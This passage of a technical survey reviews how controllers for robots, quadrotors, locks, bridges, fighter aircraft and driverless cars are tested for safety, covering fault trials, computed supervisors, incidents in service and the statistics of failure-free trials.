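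The repaired cruise controllers depend on the car in front keeping a constant speed. Suppose both cars are going 30 metres per second, 10 metres apart. In the model this is safe because the gap is not closing. But if the car in front brakes hard and the one behind brakes equally hard half a second later, the second car needs 15 metres more to stop and hits the first. The safety proof still holds for the model, but it does not cover this event.

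A statistical guarantee can fail even if the simulator includes every event, because the guarantee also depends on how often each event occurs. Suppose a robot always falls on ice, and ice appears in one in a thousand simulated scenarios. The robot may well pass a test that allows 1 per cent failures. But if a fifth of its real journeys are icy, it will fall on at least a fifth of all its real journeys.

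In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) assume instead that the designer does not know in advance which actions are catastrophic. One of their examples is a dog that jumps in front of a self-driving car. Their shield begins as an empty table. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the shield adds the action and the state to the table and blocks that combination from then on. Several agents can share one table, so when one car makes a mistake, the shield stops the rest of the fleet from repeating it.

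In a small simulated environment, a policy with this shield took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than policies trained by the same method without the shield or by several safe reinforcement learning methods. The advantage was greatest when several agents shared their experience. But each entry is added to the table only after a catastrophe. If 200 combinations of state and action are catastrophic, the fleet may have to experience all 200, and the rarest may still be missing from the table after years of driving.

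The method also needs someone to identify the action that caused the harm, which may come many steps before the accident. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent gets this information immediately. They suggest that it could come from running a simulator backwards or from experts like those who investigate air accidents. In the one-place buffer, the last event before an overflow is always "finish", which no shield can block. The investigator would have to trace the overflow back to the decision to allow "start" while the buffer was full, even though the same decision may have been harmless many times before.

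## Experiments in which actuators or sensors fail

In most simulated tests of shields, every motor and sensor works correctly. In a fault trial, researchers make one of them fail and watch what the policy does. To interpret the success rate, we need to know whether the policy had trained with the same fault and whether any controller could have succeeded with the parts that still worked.

### Quadrotors that lose a rotor

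In *Learning-Based Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor with Rotor Failure*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to keep a quadrotor, which has no spare rotor, flying after any single rotor loses some or all of its thrust. In each ten-second training run, the simulator weakened a random rotor by a random amount after five seconds. The policy is not told about the fault, but it receives the measured acceleration, which stops matching the commanded thrust when a rotor fails.

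The test quadrotor weighs 0.764 kilograms, so it needs about 7.5 newtons of thrust to hover. If one rotor stops, the opposite one must nearly stop too, or the quadrotor tips over. The other two must then supply about 3.7 newtons each. Each can supply 13, which leaves plenty of thrust to control height and position. But these two rotors turn in the same direction, which makes the quadrotor spin. A controller may still be able to keep it near a given point, but no controller could keep it facing forward.

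Chen and colleagues report only that the policy kept control in "most" of 10,000 simulated flights with random faults. A real quadrotor flown by the policy with one rotor completely stopped stayed within 0.31 metres of its target position. Two earlier designs that also used one controller for all cases strayed by more than 1.5 metres and more than 6 metres. Chen and colleagues took those figures from the earlier papers, so differences between the aircraft may explain part of the gap. Their own flights were slow and used an external motion capture system to measure position.

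The alternative is to detect the fault and switch to another mode of control. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did this without a learned policy in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025). Their controller plans ahead with a model of the quadrotor, and when a detector detects a failed rotor, it sets that rotor's thrust to zero in the model. They compared their detector with an earlier one in groups of 20 simulated flights, using the same type of controller with both.

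| Fault and flight phase | Detection time, new detector | Detection time, earlier detector | Success, new detector | Success, earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller lost, hovering | 0.105 s | 0.216 s | 100% | 100% |
| Motor stopped, hovering | 0.032 s | 0.207 s | 100% | 100% |
| Propeller lost, following a path | 0.184 s | 0.253 s | 90% | 60% |
| Motor stopped, following a path | 0.028 s | 0.225 s | 100% | 70% |

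The earlier, slower detector did no harm while the quadrotor hovered, but it did when the quadrotor was following a curved path at 2 metres per second. Take-off left even less time to detect the fault. The quadrotor climbed away with the new detector, which needed 0.02 seconds, but crashed with the earlier one, which needed about 0.19 seconds. Whether a system survives a given fault can therefore depend on its state when the fault occurs, as in Dai and Lin's condition for actuators that fail during a run.

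In a real test, an experimenter hit a propeller of the hovering quadrotor with a wooden stick. The detector recognised the stopped motor within 27 milliseconds, but the quadrotor still dropped from 1 metre to 0.45 metres before it recovered. It would have hit the ground if it had been hovering at half a metre.

Chen and colleagues also simulated two designs that detect a rotor failure and then switch controllers. Detection took about 0.1 seconds, and the quadrotor tilted further than under their own policy. Their policy also contains something like a detector. It has four controller networks, one for each rotor that might fail, and a selector network that sets the weight of each. The main difference is that training adjusts the selector and the controllers together. A separate detector has the advantage of signalling clearly that the plant has changed, and a supervisor could use that signal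 to switch to a stricter rule.

Partial faults are easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulated rotors that lost part of their thrust. Its policy succeeded in 95 per cent of flights, compared with 86 per cent for existing adaptation methods. *MAVEN* (2026) fitted a real quadrotor with one undersized propeller and changed its position between sets of trials, so the policy had to infer which rotor was weak. The quadrotor kept flying fast and safely at every severity tested.

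Controlling a quadrotor that has lost two rotors is much harder, and Zhou and colleagues do not solve this problem. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as future work. According to Chen and colleagues, a quadrotor that loses two neighbouring rotors, or any three, is controllable only if they fail one after another. A crash after two neighbouring rotors stop at the same moment is therefore not evidence against the policy.

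### Legged robots with a weak joint

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai et al., 2026) studied a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The arm makes faults more dangerous because the robot leans towards whatever it reaches for, possibly onto the damaged leg. The system estimates which leg joint has failed and passes the estimate to both the walking policy and a second network, which changes the body's posture to keep weight off that leg. In a test with a new fault every second, the estimator found the right joint within about 0.05 seconds.

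Zhong and colleagues compared their system with an earlier controller that had no provision for faults. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the robot had to walk and then reach for targets with one joint weakened. The table gives the share of trials without a fall for three of the joints.

| Weak joint | Earlier controller, 10% of torque left | New system, 10% of torque left | Earlier controller, no torque | New system, no torque |
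|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-left calf | Failed at once | 84.5% | Failed at once | 67.2% |
| Front-right thigh | 52.3% | 93.4% | 39.4% | 84.3% |
| Rear-right hip | 63.2% | 96.2% | 50.2% | 89.8% |

Averaged over six joints with no torque, the new system stayed up in 80.8 per cent of trials. The rate was 70.3 per cent without the posture network and 52.5 per cent when the walking policy did not receive the fault estimate. Giving the policy an estimate of which joint has failed therefore helps a great deal, even when the policy responds without a formal switch.

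The system still fell in about a third of the trials with a dead front calf joint. A controller that made the robot lie down as soon as it detected the fault might have prevented many of these falls, but the robot would have had to stop walking and reaching, which the trial required. A switching supervisor would enforce this kind of degraded rule, but a trial that scores only the original task cannot show how well it would work.

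Zhong and colleagues also transferred the system to a real robot without retraining it. They show the robot regaining its gait after a rear calf joint lost power as it walked, and completing a pick-and-place task with a failed front hip joint.

A heavier robot has less room for quick corrections. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 68-kilogram quadruped to handle a sudden loss of power in one joint. They tested each policy on 1,024 simulated robots, cutting power to a random joint 5 seconds into a 25-second run. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often responded by walking on three legs.

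The policy infers the fault from recent joint positions and commands. Most of the improvement came from giving it two successive observations instead of one, and longer histories added little. The second observation matters because a single joint position doesn't show whether the joint is responding to its command. On the real robot, the policy kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power. This shows that the policy can handle the fault on hardware, but not how often it would fail.

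*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) goes further by disabling whole legs, including both hind legs at once. It compares separate expert policies for different faults with a single policy trained by a standard method, in simulation and on a real robot. As with the quadrotor, using separate experts makes the learned policy close to a design that switches controllers.

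### When too little is left to control

An average over many faults can mix cases that a better policy could solve with cases that no policy could. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tests simulated robots under 14,716 combinations of weakened joints. A network estimates each joint's remaining strength, from none to full, and the policy uses the estimate to shift work to the healthier joints.

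One of the robots is an arm with seven joints. Under faults, a policy trained without faults stacked cubes in 12.2 per cent of attempts. A policy trained on faults but without the estimator did no better, at 11.1 per cent, while the full method reached 27.4 per cent. For opening a cabinet drawer, the success rates were 59.6, 64.8 and 72.6 per cent, in the same order.

For each task, the tests covered every combination of one to four weakened arm joints at four levels of severity, a total of 392 conditions. In 91 of these, two or more joints are completely dead, which leaves at most five working joints. An arm generally needs six to bring its gripper to any position and orientation within reach. Some tasks need fewer, and a dead joint may happen to be in a useful position, but in many of the 91 conditions the task was probably impossible. Failing to stack a cube is also different from causing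 harm, since an arm with four dead joints can still be safe if it can stop.

A walking humanoid cannot always stop safely. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports a test in which a real humanoid's motors produced no torque for half a second, as in a brief power cut, and the robot regained its balance without falling. The policy's commands had no effect during the outage, so whether the robot fell depended on its posture when the power failed and on what the policy did afterwards. A long enough outage would end in a fall under any policy.

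*SafeFall* (2025) assumes that some falls will happen and presents a way to limit the damage. Its fall predictor learned from 81,920 simulated runs, each with one to three causes of falls that the researchers had identified on hardware, such as sensor drift and foot slippage. When the predictor predicts that the robot can no longer recover, a protective policy takes over. But the falls in the data all came from one walking controller, so the predictor learns when that controller cannot recover, even though another controller might have recovered in some of those runs.

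### Cameras that go black or freeze

A sensor fault leaves every motor working but can make the policy choose the wrong commands. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One camera views the scene and another sits on the robot's wrist. Suh and colleagues blacked out one camera or froze it on its last image, either from the start or after the gripper had closed on an object.

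The table gives results for one of the models, π0.5, which also received the arm's position. Each condition had 150 simulated episodes. The last two columns are for faults present from the start. "High force" means a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row.

| Camera fault | Success, fault from start | Success, fault after grasp | Episodes with high force | Episodes with excessive joint speed |
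|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 77.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 69.3% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

The policy had not trained with these faults and had no signal that an image was out of date. Success was low with both black and frozen camera images, but the frozen ones were far more dangerous because the arm kept acting on an outdated scene. The arm moved less when the image was black.

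In ten trials per condition on a real arm, the model put a block in a bowl every time when the cameras worked. It succeeded nine times when the scene camera was black, five times when it was frozen, and never when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the black scene camera, the arm also touched something it should not have, which a count of completed tasks would not show.

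The arm still obeyed every command, so a supervisor could have responded safely by stopping it. The camera failures should also be fairly easy to detect. A black image is obvious, and an exactly repeated image suggests a freeze, because sensor noise makes successive images from a real camera differ almost every time. Stopping can be harmful, for instance if the arm is pressing on something, but here it would have prevented much of the uncontrolled motion.

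Suh and colleagues instead tried to keep the task going by retraining π0.5 with one camera blacked out in 20 per cent of the training samples. This also helped with frozen images, raising success from 2.7 to 53 per cent for the scene camera and from 0 to 30 per cent for the wrist camera. But in a version of the model that did not receive the arm's position, the retraining increased unwanted contact when the wrist camera froze, from 5.9 to 10 per cent of steps. Another remedy was to replace the model's internal representation of the faulty image with an average from normal images. With a black scene camera, this raised success from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, but the share of episodes in which the arm displaced other objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent.

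A policy can also avoid depending on a vulnerable sensor. *REFLEX* (2026) describes a policy that steadies a drone after a collision. Hard collisions corrupt the drone's estimates of its position and velocity, so the policy does not use them. It also does not use estimates of heading or altitude. Without these estimates, the policy can steady the drone but cannot by itself return it to a particular place.

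### How far a plant may differ from its model

Fault trials sample a few deviations from normal behaviour. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, check many of them by calculation. They represent a fault as a set d of one or more transitions added to the plant model's original set R, so the deviated plant has the transitions R ∪ d. The supervisor tolerates d if the deviated plant still cannot break the safety rule. The analysis lists the largest sets d that the supervisor tolerates.

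Shih and colleagues first consider a machine with a one-place buffer. The combined model has 6 states and 3 events, so there are 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conceivable transitions. Seven are already in the model, and the other 101 can form 2¹⁰¹ sets, far too many to check. Most of those 101 transitions make no physical sense, such as a machine delivering parts it never received. The researchers therefore used a language model, GPT-5.2, to list the plausible ones, and a conventional program then checked every combination of them.

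GPT-5.2 listed 18 transitions for the buffer, and the supervisor tolerates 15 of them together. It does not tolerate a silent failure to unload. In that case, the supervisor registers the event "out" while the part is still in the buffer and lets the machine make another part, which causes an overflow. As in the earlier example of a buffer without a sensor, the only safe option would be to stop after the first part.

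The second example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose overdoses killed patients. The supervisor tolerates seven of nine listed deviations, including an operator who presses "enter" repeatedly. It fails if the operator selects the electron beam by mistake and then has to choose again. Shih and colleagues say this same sequence caused the real accidents.

The third example, a communication protocol, has two largest tolerated sets instead of one, each with eight transitions. The supervisor tolerates each of these transitions alone but not all of them together, so testing one fault at a time would miss such a combination.

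The check is exact for the listed transitions, but the list may be incomplete. Shih and colleagues also used a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and judged by hand which suggestions were physically possible. For the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 listed six possible deviations and Claude listed eight, but only five were on both lists, so GPT-5.2 had missed at least three. For the protocol, it had missed at least 55. Claude's lists were longer, so the program could not finish checking two of the three within 24 hours. Newer language models may produce better lists, but the guarantee will still cover only the listed transitions.

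The supervisors in these examples are finite automata, as many shields are, so the same method could apply to a shield around a learned policy. For the policy itself, *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) defines a similar tolerance and searches for small deviations that lead to a violation. Like simulation, this search can find a failure but cannot prove there is none.

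### What trials without a failure can rule out

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, n clean trials rule out every failure rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent, which means every rate above

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 20 trials, this bound is close to 3/n. Zhou and colleagues report no failures in 20 simulated flights, which rules out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. The ten trials without failure on the real arm with working cameras rule out rates above 26 per cent.

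The tests in *ReLoco* (2026) show how much depends on which trials count. Researchers kicked a standing humanoid robot 47 times. Five kicks did not knock it over, and eight immediately triggered the hardware's protection system. In the other 34 trials the robot fell and the policy stayed active, and it got the robot back up every time. A kick is not a component fault, but the calculation is the same:

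1 − 0.05^(1/34) ≈ 0.084.

The 34 recoveries rule out failure rates above 8.4 per cent when the policy is allowed to continue. An owner who needs the robot to get up by itself would also count the eight protective stops as failures. Eight failures in 42 trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 32 per cent.

The same robot also walked outdoors for about ten minutes without falling. If falls occur at a constant rate, this rules out only rates above about 18 falls per hour.

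Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 250 hours at five minutes each. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. Thousands of successful trials with an unpowered knee would still not show what happens when the knee locks.

These are failure rates after a fault has occurred, so the overall risk also depends on how often the fault occurs. If a quadrotor's motor stops once in 10,000 flight hours, and the quadrotor then crashes at most 14 per cent of the time, this fault would cause at most about one crash in 71,000 flight hours. Fault trials can provide the crash rate after a motor stops, but the estimate of how often motors stop must come from records of motors in use.

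## The record of supervisors and safety systems in service

The quadrotor calculation needed the rate at which motors stop in use, but published records of safety systems in service rarely include such rates. They do show what happened after an event that the safety system could not prevent, and sometimes whether the designers had planned for it.

### Supervisors for Dutch locks and bridges

Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the main Dutch roads and waterways, has funded much of the practical work on computed supervisors. One large model covers the Algera complex near Rotterdam, where a drawbridge crosses a ship lock. In *Modeling for Supervisor Synthesis*, Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues computed a single supervisor for the complex that controls 80 actuators using 96 sensors and 63 operator commands. They published a small automaton for each type of component, and adding up the events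 in these automata gives the event counts in the table.

| | Lock | Bridge | Lock and bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable events | 106 | 64 | 170 |
| Uncontrollable events | 158 | 103 | 261 |
| Requirements | 306 | 155 | 491 |
| States of the plant | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| States under supervision | 1.1 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10¹² | 4.5 × 10³⁴ |
| Computing time | 2 seconds | 114 seconds | 35 minutes |

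Of the 261 uncontrollable events, 188 are sensor signals, 65 are operator commands, 8 are timers running out, and none are component failures. The supervisor can prevent an operator's command from being carried out, but it has less control over ships, because a skipper can sail past a red light.

The algorithm added surprisingly few conditions. They applied only to opening the gates and closing the paddles (the hatches in the gates that let water through), and were needed to satisfy a single rule about the combined positions of the gates and paddles. Controllability required no conditions on other events, because nearly all of Rijkswaterstaat's rules have the form "this actuator may do X only when Y". Only a controllable event can break such a rule, so the rule always meets the controllability condition.

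One rule allows the bridge to open only when all the barriers are closed. This restricts when the bridge's motor can start, but doesn't forbid the state in which the bridge is open and a barrier is missing. If a lorry knocked a barrier off while the bridge was open, cars could drive towards the gap even though the supervisor had obeyed every rule. The model excludes this event because it lets a barrier's position change only while the barrier's motor is running. If the model included the lorry and the rule forbade the dangerous state, the algorithm would never let the bridge open for ships.

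Reijnen and colleagues tested the supervisor in simulation, using Rijkswaterstaat's acceptance tests for normal operation and for the emergency stop, but not those for component malfunctions. One test revealed unsafe behaviour, although the supervisor met every specified requirement. The lock gates on the sea side could close while ships still had permission to leave, because the original specification lacked a rule that these gates may close only when the bridge's traffic lights show red to ships. Rijkswaterstaat has since added the rule to its safety requirements.

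A misprint in the requirements for the lock at Tilburg could have had a similar effect. Fokkink reports in *Formal Stuff can be Surprisingly Useful* that a chart of the connections between components showed one stop button with far fewer connections than the others, because someone had written "stop4" instead of "stop3" in several places. The algorithm could not have caught this, since a supervisor that responds to the wrong button satisfies a rule that names that button.

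*Supervisor Synthesis*, by Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, reports that computed code has also run successfully on the Oisterwijksebaan bridge, which rotates to let ships through the Wilhelmina canal. The bridge has 39 actuators, 51 sensors and 26 operator commands. For one test, Rijkswaterstaat closed it to traffic for a night and replaced its control software with the generated code. Professional operators ran the standard site tests, which all succeeded, and noticed no difference from the old controller. This is good evidence that the theory can produce working software for a real bridge, but one night of testing provides little evidence of how the software handles worn switches or broken cables.

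The bridge relies partly on its hardware to handle such faults. The code runs on a safety controller, an industrial computer that compares its signals and puts the actuators into a preset safe state if they don't match. The theory also allows faults to be included in the model, as described earlier. Fokkink and colleagues mention a fault-tolerant supervisor computed for the Algera bridge, and *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* (2021) describes one that was implemented and tested.

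A record without accidents does not show that control software is reliable. Fokkink begins his case for computed supervisors with two news reports about Dutch control software. In 2016, Rijkswaterstaat replaced the controls of the bridges and locks on the Afsluitdijk, a dam across the former Zuiderzee. In 2019, it found that software problems had made the controls unreliable. A regional broadcaster attributed the absence of accidents to attentive bridge and lock keepers, and Rijkswaterstaat responded to the problems by adding staff and cameras. At another bridge, in Burgum, the barriers repeatedly failed to rise again. This blocking kept the cars safe but left them unable to cross.

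### A fighter aircraft that recovers by itself

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for a repair, so its safety system must be able to force an event as well as forbid one. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls it up. According to Air Combat Command, the system is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. It works without any action from the pilot. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it, so a disoriented pilot could cancel a correct recovery.

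Air & Space Forces Magazine described a case in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright before it could crash. The system did not need a model of fainting because it responds to the aircraft's path towards the ground, whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented. A supervisor designed this way can handle causes that nobody listed, if the recovery manoeuvre still works.

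That condition excludes many accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the system as a way to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pulling up won't save an aircraft with too little speed or a jammed control surface, and a separate system handles avoiding other aircraft. According to Weber (2024), *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, crashes in which a controllable aircraft flies into the ground account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the deaths in these crashes. If it can also prevent 98 per cent of the aircraft losses in them, it could prevent about 74 per cent of all pilot deaths but only about 25 per cent of all aircraft losses. The gap is plausible because pilots can often eject after an engine failure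 but not when they are unconscious.

The laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because its total is more recent. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the US Air Force's F-16s. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast, although the comparison is inexact if the count includes allied aircraft.

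These totals cannot confirm the 98 per cent estimate because they include only saves. To calculate a success rate, an investigator would also need every case in which an aircraft with a working system hit the ground. Even if there were none, 12 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The estimate must rest on other evidence, such as an analysis of past crashes.

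Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two fatal ground collisions in November and December 2014, just after the Air Force had begun to install Auto GCAS. They count against the system only if those aircraft already carried it. A full assessment would need the flight hours with and without the system, and the number of unnecessary recoveries, since pilots have a reason to override a system that often interrupts harmless manoeuvres.

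### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates driverless taxis whose software relies heavily on machine learning. In November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the cars behind them. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

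The cars could brake, change lanes or leave the freeway, but they could not prevent a road crew from closing a lane. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, which led to restrictions and corrective measures, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem. The designers had therefore identified this kind of event before the November incidents and tried to correct the policy's response, but the correction was not good enough.

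The right fix depends on why the cars entered. If they did not recognise the closure, the problem was observation, and a shield with the rule "never enter a closed lane" would not have helped if it used the same faulty information. If the cars recognised the closure and drove in anyway, even a simple shield could have stopped them.

Until Waymo finds a reliable repair, the DMV's order works much like the deletion algorithm. Nobody in the car can disable "crew closes lane", but the company can disable the earlier event "enter freeway". The ban also blocks many harmless journeys, just as the supervisor blocks harmless starts when it disables "start" while the buffer is full. Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in every market, including those outside California, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had offered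 such rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The California ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, which would take a long time using only evidence from driving. If the cars handled 300 closures in a row without an error, Waymo could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that they mishandle fewer than about 1 per cent of closures. The closures would also have to vary as real ones do, because 300 passes of the same row of cones would be much weaker evidence.

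### When stopping is safe

Many safety systems stop everything as a fallback. Under Dai and Lin's condition for actuator faults, a complete stop is safe if no sequence of uncontrollable events can then lead to harm.

Stopping all moving parts is usually enough to make the Princess Marijke locks in the Netherlands safe in an emergency. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (2025) describes emergency buttons that do this and turn a lock's green lights red. Nothing may move again until someone cancels the emergency. A halted gate generally stays where it is, but if a paddle stops while open, water keeps flowing through it until the levels on both sides are equal. If a ship is caught on the wall of a chamber that is emptying, the water would keep falling after the motors stopped, so the paddle would have to close.

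Whether a car can safely stop in its lane depends on the road. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react to the stationary car and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 11 metres per second, a normal city speed, that driver needs about 27 metres to stop. At 29 metres per second on a freeway, the distance is about 114 metres, which may be further than the driver can see around a bend. The arrival of the approaching car is an uncontrollable event for the stopped one. Stopping in a freeway lane is often unsafe for this reason, and a system that relies on stopping needs to reach the shoulder or an exit first.

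Stopping can also be safe for one car but harmful when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but a surge of requests had created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

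Remote help had been a reasonable fallback for isolated problems. A single power cut caused the same problem at hundreds of junctions at once, but only a limited number of people were available to answer. Testing one car at one dark junction would probably have missed this shortage of staff. A model of the fleet would have needed to include the shared staff as a component, just as the model of two switches in series needed an event for the power surge that could weld both.

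### Thrusters that controllers could not switch off

On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, its thrusters unexpectedly began firing and turned the station. Flight controllers could not switch them off at once. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, told *The New York Times* that Nauka could receive commands only directly from a ground station in Russia, and that the space station was more than an hour away from passing over one.

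The controllers resorted to firing other thrusters in the opposite direction, first those of another Russian module, Zvezda, and then those of a docked cargo ship. The theory of lost inputs describes this kind of compensation. Nauka's thrusters eventually stopped. The controllers regained control of the station's orientation after about 47 minutes, and nobody was hurt.

Vladimir Solovyov, who led flight operations for the Russian part of the station, blamed a brief software failure that made the module carry out a command to fire its engines for withdrawal. The module's command link was available only during part of each orbit, so "fire thrusters" was uncontrollable the rest of the time. An engineer could easily have classified the event as controllable because the link worked, but a model that left out when commands could arrive would have overstated what the controllers could prevent.

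The first public accounts also understated how far the station turned. NASA initially said it had turned about 45 degrees. Scoville later put the total at about 540 degrees, or one and a half full turns, which is twelve times the first figure.

### Crash rates, near misses and rare events

Waymo publishes a comparison based on distance travelled, which the reports on fighter aircraft lack. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. In the method published for earlier versions of this comparison, Waymo counts crashes per mile regardless of who caused them. It estimates the human rate from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same areas, then adjusts for where its cars drive and for injuries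 never reported to the police.

Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on its estimate of the human injury-crash rate. But that estimate would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference. This is strong evidence that a learned policy can have fewer injury crashes than people do in ordinary driving in the areas Waymo serves.

The low crash rate is weak evidence of how the cars handle construction closures. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in the crash statistics. Even if one of the cars had injured a worker, the average over 270 million miles would hardly have changed. The low rate is therefore compatible with the DMV's concern, which is about what the cars do when they meet a closure. The number of closures the cars encountered also matters, because three wrong entries in 30 would be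 far more alarming than three in 30,000.

Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison. Road traffic in the United States kills about 1.2 people per 100 million vehicle miles, or about three people per 270 million miles. With so few deaths expected, one or two more or fewer would change the result greatly, and cars exactly as dangerous as average traffic would have about a 4 per cent chance of causing no deaths over that distance. The national average is a rough guide because city streets and rural roads have different death rates.

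Near misses are more frequent and could provide more data, but someone has to notice and report them. Part of the evidence in the freeway case was a widely shared video of the car at the traffic break. A similar incident on an empty road at night might never reach a regulator. Accident statistics also omit software errors that an attentive keeper on the Afsluitdijk corrects.

Supervisors and shields could fill part of this gap by recording every command they refuse and every action they replace, along with how often the situation arose. Fokkink and colleagues describe a related method for finding the cause of a failure, which they tried on the Oisterwijksebaan bridge. It reconstructs an automaton of what the bridge did and compares it with the model of what the bridge should have done. Such a comparison can reveal a sensor that changes while its motor is off, which the Algera model treats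 as impossible. It misses any event that no sensor records, such as a person walking onto a bridge without a detector for people.
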